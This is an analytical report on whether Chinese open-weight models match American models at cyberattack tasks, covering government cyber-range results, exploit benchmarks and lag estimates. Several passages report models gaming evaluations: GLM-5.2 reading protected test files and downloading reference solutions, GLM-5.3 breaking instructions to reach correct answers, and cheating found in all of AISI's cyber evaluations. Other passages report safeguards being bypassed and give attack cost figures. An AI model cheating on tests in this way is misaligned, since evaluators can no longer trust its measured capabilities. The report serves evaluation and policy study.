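AISI and CAISI ran a limited set of tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The main one was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 vulnerabilities, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each vulnerability, the model tries to achieve a series of increasingly serious results. It first tries to reach the faulty code and crash the program. It then tries to read and change the program's memory at will, and next to redirect the program to instructions of the model's choosing. The last step is to run its own code on the target, which is what an attacker usually wants.

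*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 earned its score through partial progress alone and never reached the highest level, which the American models reached on about half the tasks. That difference matters more than the gap in overall scores, because turning a crash into a working exploit for V8 takes rare expertise.

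Kimi K3 may still be able to write such an exploit, despite its result of 0 in 41. If the tasks are equally hard and independent, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7%, and a patient attacker could try many more than 41 flaws. The benchmark also covers a single, heavily protected program. Many criminals attack much less protected targets, such as outdated office equipment and neglected websites, and ExploitBench does not directly measure how well Kimi K3 could write exploits for those.

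On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best American models now finish it in 6 or 7 of 10. NIST based its conclusion about small, weakly defended networks on Kimi K3's one complete run.

These results give two estimates of Kimi K3's lag. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, a February model, so by that measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. But Kimi K3 also succeeded completely once, and it was released just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. The shorter estimate is more relevant to an attacker who can easily keep trying, since at a success rate of one in ten, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least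 one success. The average is more relevant to an attacker who needs the first attempt to work, and who would probably still find Kimi K3 inadequate.

CAISI also combines benchmark results into one overall cyber score, on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. Most models' scores are based on several kinds of cyber task, but Kimi K3's is based on ExploitBench alone. Its score therefore has a wider margin of error, and may be too low if exploit writing is the model's weakest area.

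AISI had planned to run its 70 short tasks on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but its website's publications list showed no such result by late October. CAISI updated the joint assessment on 12 August and appears to have published no cyber test of a Chinese model since. The July figures are therefore still the best government evidence on how well Chinese models write exploits, though Moonshot has replaced the model they describe.

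### Kimi K3.1 Pro

By July, "The Last Ones" had become too easy to show differences between the best American models. AISI built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and used three of them for its December comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5. AISI called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models worked through the same software, using the tools of Kali Linux, a standard security-testing kit, without internet access. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the earlier limit.

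The first range, "Doing Life", represents a small company that has followed basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and computers sign their messages to each other so that an intruder cannot easily forge them. The model starts inside the network and has 23 steps to complete. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 20 steps, while Mythos 5 finished in 2 of 10 and averaged 19.

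"Doing Life Advanced" is a harder version. The model starts outside the network with no password, and its only target is a vulnerable website that the designers left exposed. The machines inside have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never got past step 21, but their average performance was similar.

The results on these ranges address the objection that "The Last Ones" had almost no defenses. On Doing Life, both models got around antivirus software. Both failed more often than they succeeded, so basic precautions may still stop many attempts, but those precautions no longer reliably stop a model that anyone can download.

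A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 in total for each success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, which few criminal groups would struggle to afford.

Neither model finished the third range, "Zero Energy", in 12 attempts each. The designers planted a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal in the other ranges, but not in Zero Energy, where a security review found no way in. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its last run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

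Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and that a setup mistake had given the model a head start. This makes the result somewhat less impressive, but the difference between 12 successes and none is far too large to be explained by luck.

Whether Chinese models have reached near parity depends on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched June's best closed models on two of the three new ranges. By the time it came out in October, OpenAI already had a model that could do something Kimi K3.1 Pro could not do at all. Keeping Mythos 5 from attackers now makes little difference to the kinds of intrusion tested on those two ranges, because attackers can download an equivalent. But restricting access to an unguarded GPT-6.2 Astra still denies them a capability.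 Faisal reported that AISI expects today's closed models to have open-weight equivalents during 2027.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. This is a little surprising because, according to AsiaOne, Moonshot had said it reduced the model's offensive abilities. The reduction may have affected abilities that the ranges hardly use. AISI did not test exploit writing this time, so its results don't show whether the model improved on Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41.

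AISI said that the lag had "broadly held" since July, but the two estimates come from different tests. The July estimate of four to seven months came from short tasks and older cyber ranges, while the December estimate of four and a half months comes from one pair of models on new ranges. The December estimate also depends on June being the right starting point. If the original Mythos Preview could have done as well as Mythos 5 on these ranges, the lag would be about six and a half months. In either case, open models had repeated the spring jump within the usual period, which AISI had been unable to predict in July.

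### How far the results carry over to real attacks

AISI's newer ranges have no active defenders either, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model can try a password, fail, and try another hundred. In a real company, defenders might respond to a failed attempt by disconnecting a machine or changing every password, which would make the next attempt harder. The success rates in these tests are therefore probably too high for organizations that monitor their networks well, but they may be about right for the many that have no one watching at night, or at all.

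Planted routes also make the task easier, because they guarantee a way through. A real network may have no route that the model can find, although large and neglected networks usually have several. The Doing Life ranges also leave out cloud services, which many companies now use for much of their data. On the other hand, the models in the December tests had no internet connection, so they could not look up published exploits or download new tools, as a real attacker's model could.

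These gaps affect the lag less than the success rates. A missing security team helps both models, so the comparison can still be fair even if both scores are too high. The lag would be wrong if active defenders hindered one model much more than the other, for example because its activity was easier to detect. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and incident response, but the tests of Chinese models published so far have had neither.

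The effect of cheating is harder to judge. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing what the task is meant to test, for instance by finding the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If one model cheats more than another, the measured lag between them could be too short or too long.

The full solves support only limited conclusions because there were so few attempts. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a range would finish it three times or fewer in 10 attempts about one time in six. The scores of 3 and 2 on Doing Life are therefore consistent with many possibilities, including either model being clearly better. The average number of steps adds some support for calling them equal, since it also reflects the failed attempts. The failures on Zero Energy also leave some doubt, because a model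 with a 10% chance of solving it would fail 12 times in a row more than a quarter of the time.

Token limits affect all of these figures. AISI has found that raising the limit changes both how capable a model looks and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A well-funded attacker has no fixed limit, and a cheap open model lets even an attacker with little money use more tokens. Comparisons at equal token counts may therefore understate what an attacker can do with a Chinese model on a given budget.

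The testers also switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure the most that each could do, but they tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers. This is reasonable for comparing ability, but an ordinary customer gets Fable 5 with its classifiers, not an unguarded Mythos 5. For someone who cannot get past those classifiers, Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably more useful for attacking a network.

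Defenders can also use Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking anyone. A small company can test its own network with it, but would have to apply to use the American equivalent. The test results cannot show whether attackers or defenders have made more use of this access.

### Lag by type of task

The table below gives the lag for each type of task, measured from one model's release to the other's. The lag for the Kimi models is somewhat longer if measured to the publication of their weights, at roughly five months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The joint assessment did not state a lag for Kimi K3, so the two figures for that model come from comparing its results with AISI's April scores.

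| Type of task | Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag | Source of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, each testing one skill | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months | AISI |
| Short tasks, each testing one skill | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 months | AISI |
| Weakly defended network, average progress | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | AISI |
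| Weakly defended network, average progress | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 5 months | NIST, AISI |
| Weakly defended network, first complete success | Kimi K3 (July 2026), 1 of 10 | Mythos Preview (April 2026), 3 of 10 | Just over 3 months, with a lower success rate | NIST, AISI |
| Network with basic defenses | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4.5 months | AISI, Faisal |
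| Complete exploits for the V8 engine | Kimi K3 (July 2026), 0 of 41 | None of the leading models, which averaged 20 of 41 | Not matched when tested in July 2026 | NIST |
| Well-secured network with no planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026), 0 of 12 | Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in every completed run | Not matched by December 2026 | Faisal, AISI |

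## Parity claims from developers and security companies

While the two governments were measuring lags of several months, news outlets were reporting that Chinese models had caught up. In June, a headline in SecureWorld's *Alert* said GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". In August, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported Z.ai's statement that the next version, GLM-5.3, had outperformed Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark.

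Companies ran the tests behind these stories, and the ones that made headlines mostly measured how well a model finds flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it worried the model could go beyond finding flaws, turning them into the building blocks of an exploit and then combining those into a complete attack.

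### Semgrep's test of GLM-5.2

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was on par with leading American models, citing tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. Graphistry tested how well models investigate security incidents, which is mostly defenders' work. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested something closer to attack, comparing ten combinations of model and harness on a single kind of flaw.

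That flaw is the insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. A program with an IDOR hands over a record to anyone who supplies its number, so a customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in a web address sees somebody else's account. Automated tools have trouble spotting the flaw because it is a missing check rather than code that looks dangerous.

Semgrep scored each combination by F1, which balances two measures. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports:

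F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

To get a high F1, a model must find many flaws without raising many false alarms. Suppose an application has 20 real flaws, and a model reports 10, of which 7 are real. Its precision is 70%, its recall is 35% and its F1 is about 47%. A model that reports a single real flaw and nothing else has perfect precision but an F1 of about 10%. A model that flags 200 places, including all 20 flaws, has perfect recall but an F1 of about 18%.

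GLM-5.2 scored 39% and cost about $0.17 per real flaw found. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Semgrep also gives a single figure of 32% for Claude Code, close to the average of those two scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20%. Among the other Chinese models, MiniMax M3 scored 23%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code 22% and DeepSeek V4 17%. Semgrep concluded that one open-weight model had caught up on this task, but that open-weight models in general had not.

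Even that conclusion is shaky, because Semgrep ran the test once, on four applications, and the models did not all use the same harness. GLM-5.2 ran in a simple harness with a prompt that suggested how to search, while the Claude models got the same prompt inside Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's newer models scored nine points below an older one. They are unlikely to be that much worse at reading code, so chance or the setup probably explains part of the spread. GPT-5.5's result is even more surprising, because it scored about half as much as GLM-5.2 here but came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's attack tests. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.5 in its own harness, which lists the places in an application where such flaws can occur and directs the model to them, the score tripled to 61%.

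Two follow-ups help show how far to trust the ranking. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* reran the test on the most complex of the four applications and found no sign that the models were gaming it. In August, Semgrep tested GLM-5.3 on the same kind of flaw (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*) and judged that it was catching up with frontier models but had not yet matched them. GLM-5.2's 11-point lead over Opus 4.8 in June was probably smaller than it looked, since a stronger successor should otherwise have been well ahead.

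Semgrep sells scanning software, and its own product took the top two places in the test. Its finding that the harness matters more than the model suits its business, which is a reason to give that finding less weight. The company has much less at stake in whether GLM-5.2 beats Claude, since its product can run on different models. It also published its caveats prominently, though the headlines overstated the results.

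Semgrep's comparison didn't include any version of Mythos, despite its title. Only approved organizations could use Mythos Preview, and when Semgrep published its results on 22 June, the government's directive had taken both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Four days later, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back for roughly 100 vetted American organizations, according to SecureWorld, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Even if testers had had access to Fable 5, its classifiers might have blocked requests to hunt for flaws. Restrictions make parity claims harder to check because few outsiders can run the restricted model on the same test.

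How well a model finds one kind of flaw is also weak evidence of how well it finds others. The security consultancy SRLabs ran four models over two codebases and found that each caught different classes of vulnerability. For example, Claude was best at reasoning about a program's overall design, and an earlier GLM model was best at tracing how data moves through it. Mythos Preview became known for finding flaws in software such as FFmpeg and FreeBSD, and those flaws have little in common with a missing check on a web page.

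For some attackers, though, IDORs are enough. Exploiting one takes no special code, only changing a number, so most of the work is finding the flaw. IDORs are also common, ranking fourth among vulnerability types reported through HackerOne, a platform that pays people for finding flaws. For a thief who wants customer records from a website built on open-source software, GLM-5.2 may already be an adequate substitute. A website with private source code is harder to attack this way, because the models in Semgrep's test could read the code and an outside attacker usually can't.

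### What GLM-5.3's scores measure

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with American and Chinese rivals on three security benchmarks:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (share of 1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (overall score) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
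| ExploitGym (of 869 tasks, two-hour limit) | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym (of 869 tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The parity headlines came from the first row, CyberGym, which uses flaws that open-source projects have already found and fixed. In the standard version, the model gets the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw. It passes if it writes an input that crashes the old program but not the repaired one. Other versions give the model more help or leave out the description. Z.ai does not say in its notes on its settings which version it used.

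CyberGym therefore mainly measures whether a model can confirm a known flaw, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Even when a model causes a crash, it may not have found a new vulnerability. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), CyberGym's creators collected 759 crashes, which yielded only 9 confirmed new vulnerabilities after manual review.

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to show that it is the better model. It beat Fable 5 by 0.7 points, or about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai's score comes from a single run. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much. CyberGym has also become too easy to separate the leading models. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 83.3%, and Kimi K3 scored 80.0% even though it had produced no complete exploits in the joint government test.

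A lab can train toward a test like this because a computer can grade it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. That requires a fast and reliable check, and checking that the old version crashes and the new one doesn't is close to ideal. Open-source projects have published thousands of repaired flaws, so a lab can build a large supply of practice tasks without using the benchmark's own. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically to improve at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai also calls the model's security skills "emergent", and both can be true if the skills grew faster than the company expected, as it says they did.

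Models can learn a great deal from such practice, and American labs can use it too. It is unclear how well the skill carries over to tasks without an automatic check. During the test, Z.ai removed the projects' version histories, which could reveal the fixes, and blocked most of the internet. Those precautions stop a model from looking up the answer, but the published fix may still have been in its training data. That risk applies to every model in the table.

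Cheating is a related concern. Z.ai disclosed that during training, GLM-5.2 sometimes read protected test files or downloaded reference solutions to raise its score. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3, in October, and found that it violated instructions while reaching correct answers, as Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 carried out some multistage attacks.

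The other rows of the table show a clear American lead. GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 by almost 24 points on ExploitBench, the government testers' main exploit benchmark. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks in six hours, a little over half of Fable 5's total and less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Going from two hours to six raised the American models' totals by about 36% and GLM-5.3's by 24%. GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 partly reflects speed, because Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model generates text, and GLM-5.3 is almost three times as fast.

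Z.ai has an interest in drawing attention to CyberGym because it sells access to its models and wants to challenge the restricted release of Mythos. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that it presented the launch as such a challenge, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have these tools too. But Z.ai also published the results that make GLM-5.3 look worse, and KrASIA reported that it acknowledged the model is better at reviewing code and finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation. These results are more credible than the narrow win on CyberGym because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

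Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also match the government's results. This is mildly reassuring, but Z.ai may have copied those scores from published results, since its notes describe only its run of GLM-5.3.

Z.ai's table lists the Anthropic model used for comparison as "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the same scores for Mythos 5. "Fallback" probably means that another model answered when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request. If so, the CyberGym score may understate what Mythos 5 can do. The fallback seems to have had little effect on the ExploitBench score, because Fable 5's 78.0% is close to the 76.2% that leading American models averaged in the government test.

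### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building exploits from start to finish without human help. According to Anthropic, this ended the head start that Project Glasswing had given defenders.

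News headlines differed on the strength of this claim. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested equality, while *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) suggested a small remaining gap. The second fits the other evidence better. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, so if GLM-5.3 is 24 points behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, it is probably some way behind Mythos Preview too. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, because it could still do so less often or against easier targets.

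Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the model it announced in April on exploits. The comparison does not establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos 5 or can move through a defended network as well as Mythos 5 can.

The report also describes tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, but these results suggest the delay achieved little.

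The comparison with Claude is less informative than it looks because Anthropic chose the techniques, and a developer has usually trained its own models to resist the attacks it knows about. Claude's safeguards can be beaten too. The June directive followed a reported bypass, although Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Stronger safeguards on GLM-5.3 would have hindered people who use Z.ai's hosted version or lack the skill to modify a model, but they would not have stopped skilled users who download the weights.

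A report like this benefits Anthropic, which sells closed models whose safeguards look more valuable when a free competitor seems dangerous. The report also supports the company's decision to hold back Mythos Preview. Epoch AI recorded that skeptics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating that model's abilities. But the report concedes that a rival can now do what Anthropic had presented as unique to Mythos Preview, and that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

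Part of the finding has independent support. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This is more recent government evidence on Chinese models' cyber abilities than the July test of Kimi K3. CAISI's ranking supports the view that GLM-5.3 was a real advance, but because it compares open models, it doesn't show how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview.

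### Where near parity holds

Parity is best supported for confirming known flaws in source code that the model can read. Several Chinese models score within a few points of the best American ones on CyberGym, but the test is nearly saturated and Z.ai ran it, so the results support only rough equality. Parity is also plausible for finding common flaws in web applications, though the evidence comes from Semgrep's small test.

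These results conflict with the government tests on how far Chinese models lag. Semgrep ranked GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.8, a current model in June, while AISI found that it matched Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. AISI's result deserves more weight because it covers many skills, with repeated attempts at each task. The conflict is also smaller than it appears, since Semgrep scored GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 only two points apart. None of the headline tests measured whether Chinese models can find new flaws in heavily examined software at the rate Mythos Preview did.

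Kimi K3's failure on all 41 exploit-writing tasks is consistent with Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3, because Z.ai's figures put GLM-5.3 far ahead of Kimi K3. By August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at least one downloadable Chinese model could apparently produce some complete exploits. But Z.ai's own figures contradict claims of parity with the best American models. Restricting those models therefore still denied skilled attackers some capability in August, while withholding a model's ability to confirm known flaws achieved very little.

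The gap in exploit writing could still close quickly. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2, scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, and solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. Both models use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training.

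## Measured trends and the forecasts made from them

A model may happen to suit one test, so researchers also combine results from many tests to estimate how far one group of models trails another. Most of the combined estimates published in 2026 put the lag on cyber tasks between four and seven months. In the spring, several people used lags of about that length to predict when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. Their predictions were nearly right for breaking into networks, but whether they were right for writing exploits depends on how strictly one defines a match.

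### How an index combines tests

The research organization Epoch AI publishes a general measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a cybersecurity version, the Cyber ECI. Averaging raw scores would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI instead estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every test, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. In simplified form, the expected score is:

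score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. If a is 0.1 and two tests have difficulties of 150 and 170, a model with an ability of 160 would score about 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. If another model took only the harder test and scored 50%, its ability would be 170. The index can therefore rank two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests.

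Epoch AI explained in June that the Cyber ECI uses about fifteen tests, including AISI's challenges and ranges, CyberGym and ExploitBench. Most measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one, from Microsoft, is specifically about defense. Some tests contain impossible tasks, and Epoch AI adjusts for this. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of the software flaws it includes can be exploited in the way the test requires, so the index treats a score of 65% as full marks.

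By October, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on the Cyber ECI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warned that some scores come from only a few tests.

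This lag looks longer than AISI's largely because of the date it was counted from. Six to seven months before October is March or April, so Epoch AI seems to have counted back from the time of writing rather than from August, when GLM-5.3 came out. At its release, GLM-5.3 was a little over four months behind Mythos Preview, which had scored higher, and a little over five months behind GPT-5.4, which had scored slightly lower. Both figures are within AISI's range of four to seven months. The estimate doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro because it came out the day after Mantell and Stewart's newsletter.

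The lag is shorter on the general index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January, up slightly from the three months estimated in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

An average like this is more reliable than the lag of any one model. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with an uncertainty interval of 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the central estimates for both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so taken alone it is consistent with a lag of anywhere from zero to eight months. The true uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller, since some errors affect all the models in the same way, but a difference of a month or two between single models still means little.

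### Time horizons

Lyptus Research measured models by time horizon, which is easier to interpret than an index score of 160. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The study used 291 tasks, from simple commands to finding and exploiting flaws. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate how long the tasks take a person, according to a summary of the study republished by 4o4 AI.

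The Decoder reported that the best models' time horizon, the length of task they complete 50% of the time, grew from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months overall and every 5.7 months from 2024 on. The open-weight model GLM-5, released in February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That lag equals one doubling at the recent rate, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the closed models' trend would predict for its release date.

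These figures depend heavily on the token limit. GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That 3.4-fold increase is about 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the recent pace. Raising the token limit fivefold therefore made more difference than the whole lag between open and closed models. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker who spends heavily on a cheap open model might make up for several months of lag. This is uncertain because Lyptus's published comparison of token limits covers a closed model.

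### Why the estimates differ

Researchers can measure a backward-looking lag by taking a new open model and finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well. Defenders with a new closed model need the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will be until an open model catches up, because that is the time they have to prepare. Nobody can measure the forward-looking lag until that open model exists.

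*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measures the backward-looking lag. It sets thresholds on each of 17 tests, usually every five percentage points, and records when the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis assigns that lag to January 2025, when the gap closed.

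Dating the same gap to September would create a problem for recent data because some recent gaps are still open, such as the one between GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range and the first open-weight success. An average of closed gaps would omit these, and they may turn out to be the longest. The backward-looking method avoids this error but can be slow to reveal a change. If Chinese labs stopped releasing models, there would be no new gaps to record, and the latest measured lag would stay the same while the real one grew.

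A daily count in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows that growth. On an index of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither the model nor its score had changed. The later figure is more useful to a defender who wants to know what attackers can download today, and the earlier one to someone judging how quickly Chinese labs catch up.

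Chance also affects which model crosses a threshold first. Suppose equally good models each average 48% on a test, with a typical error of three points either way. One model has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 50% or more, but if five are tested, the chance that at least one does is about three in four. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross early by luck, which makes the lag look longer than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. An index like the ECI is less exposed to it because it estimates each model's ability from many scores.

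Public tests also tend to give shorter lags than private ones, whose questions are kept secret. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not, and the analysis suggests that open-model developers have done this more. But the private figure may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed-model developers may also have had some access to the questions on two of the private tests.

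None of those 17 tests is a cyber test, so the eight-to-ten-month estimate should not replace the cyber estimates. AISI's own tests are mostly private and still showed a lag of four to seven months, so training on leaked questions probably doesn't explain the short cyber lag, although it may explain part of the near-tie on CyberGym.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warned in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of tests, because a test's difficulty reflects when it was designed. Recent models all score near the top on old tests, so the lag seems to vanish, while older models score near zero on new tests and are hard to tell apart. The Cyber ECI reduces the problem by linking old and new tests, but its estimates for the newest models depend heavily on the few tests that are still difficult.

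The measured lag depends on whether unreleased models are counted. IAPS notes that Mythos Preview was ready for use inside Anthropic in late February, about six weeks before the announcement, so a lag measured from the announcement understates the American research lead by that much. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so a model under gated access can reach a score months before any model in the count. Restricting access can therefore shorten the measured lag even if no Chinese lab has moved faster.

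Finally, some estimates compare American models with open-weight ones and others with Chinese ones. These groups overlap only partly, since Alibaba keeps some of its best Qwen models closed and Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, an American model. The choice has made little difference lately. *How far behind are open models?* reports nearly the same results for Chinese open models alone as for all open models, back to July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 still led the open models. By Raschka's count, Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out, so the leading open models are still Chinese.

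The choice matters more for deciding which attackers a lag applies to. The open-weight lag is the relevant one for criminals, who can download an open-weight model from any country. A Chinese intelligence service might have access to the best Chinese model, released or not, and nobody outside China can measure how far that model lags.

### A shorter lag but a similar gap in ability

The calendar lag between open and closed models shrank between 2025 and 2026, but closed models were also improving faster, so the shorter lag does not necessarily mean that the capability gap narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance was doubling about every eight months in some areas. For cyber time horizons at 80% reliability, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In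 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

If the time horizon doubles every d months and open models are L months behind, the best closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the best open models can. The table applies this formula to the published figures, so the ratios are not AISI's or Lyptus's own results. The central lags in the first two rows are the midpoints of AISI's ranges, and the ratios in brackets use the ends of those ranges.

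| Source of the lag | Lag in months | Doubling time in months | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | 8 (6 to 10) | 8 | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.4) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 5.5 (4 to 7) | 4.7 | 2.25 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| AISI, December 2026 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

The lag fell by almost a third between the first two rows, while the ratio stayed about the same or rose slightly. The ranges overlap too much to say which. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ratio would fall below 2 only if open models were less than 4.7 months behind.

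The December ratio is the least certain, because it combines a lag from one pair of models with a doubling time estimated in February, before the spring jump. IAPS cites a UK government estimate of a four-month doubling time, which would raise the ratio to about 2.2. The formula also assumes steady growth and applies a trend in time horizons to lags that AISI measured partly on other tasks.

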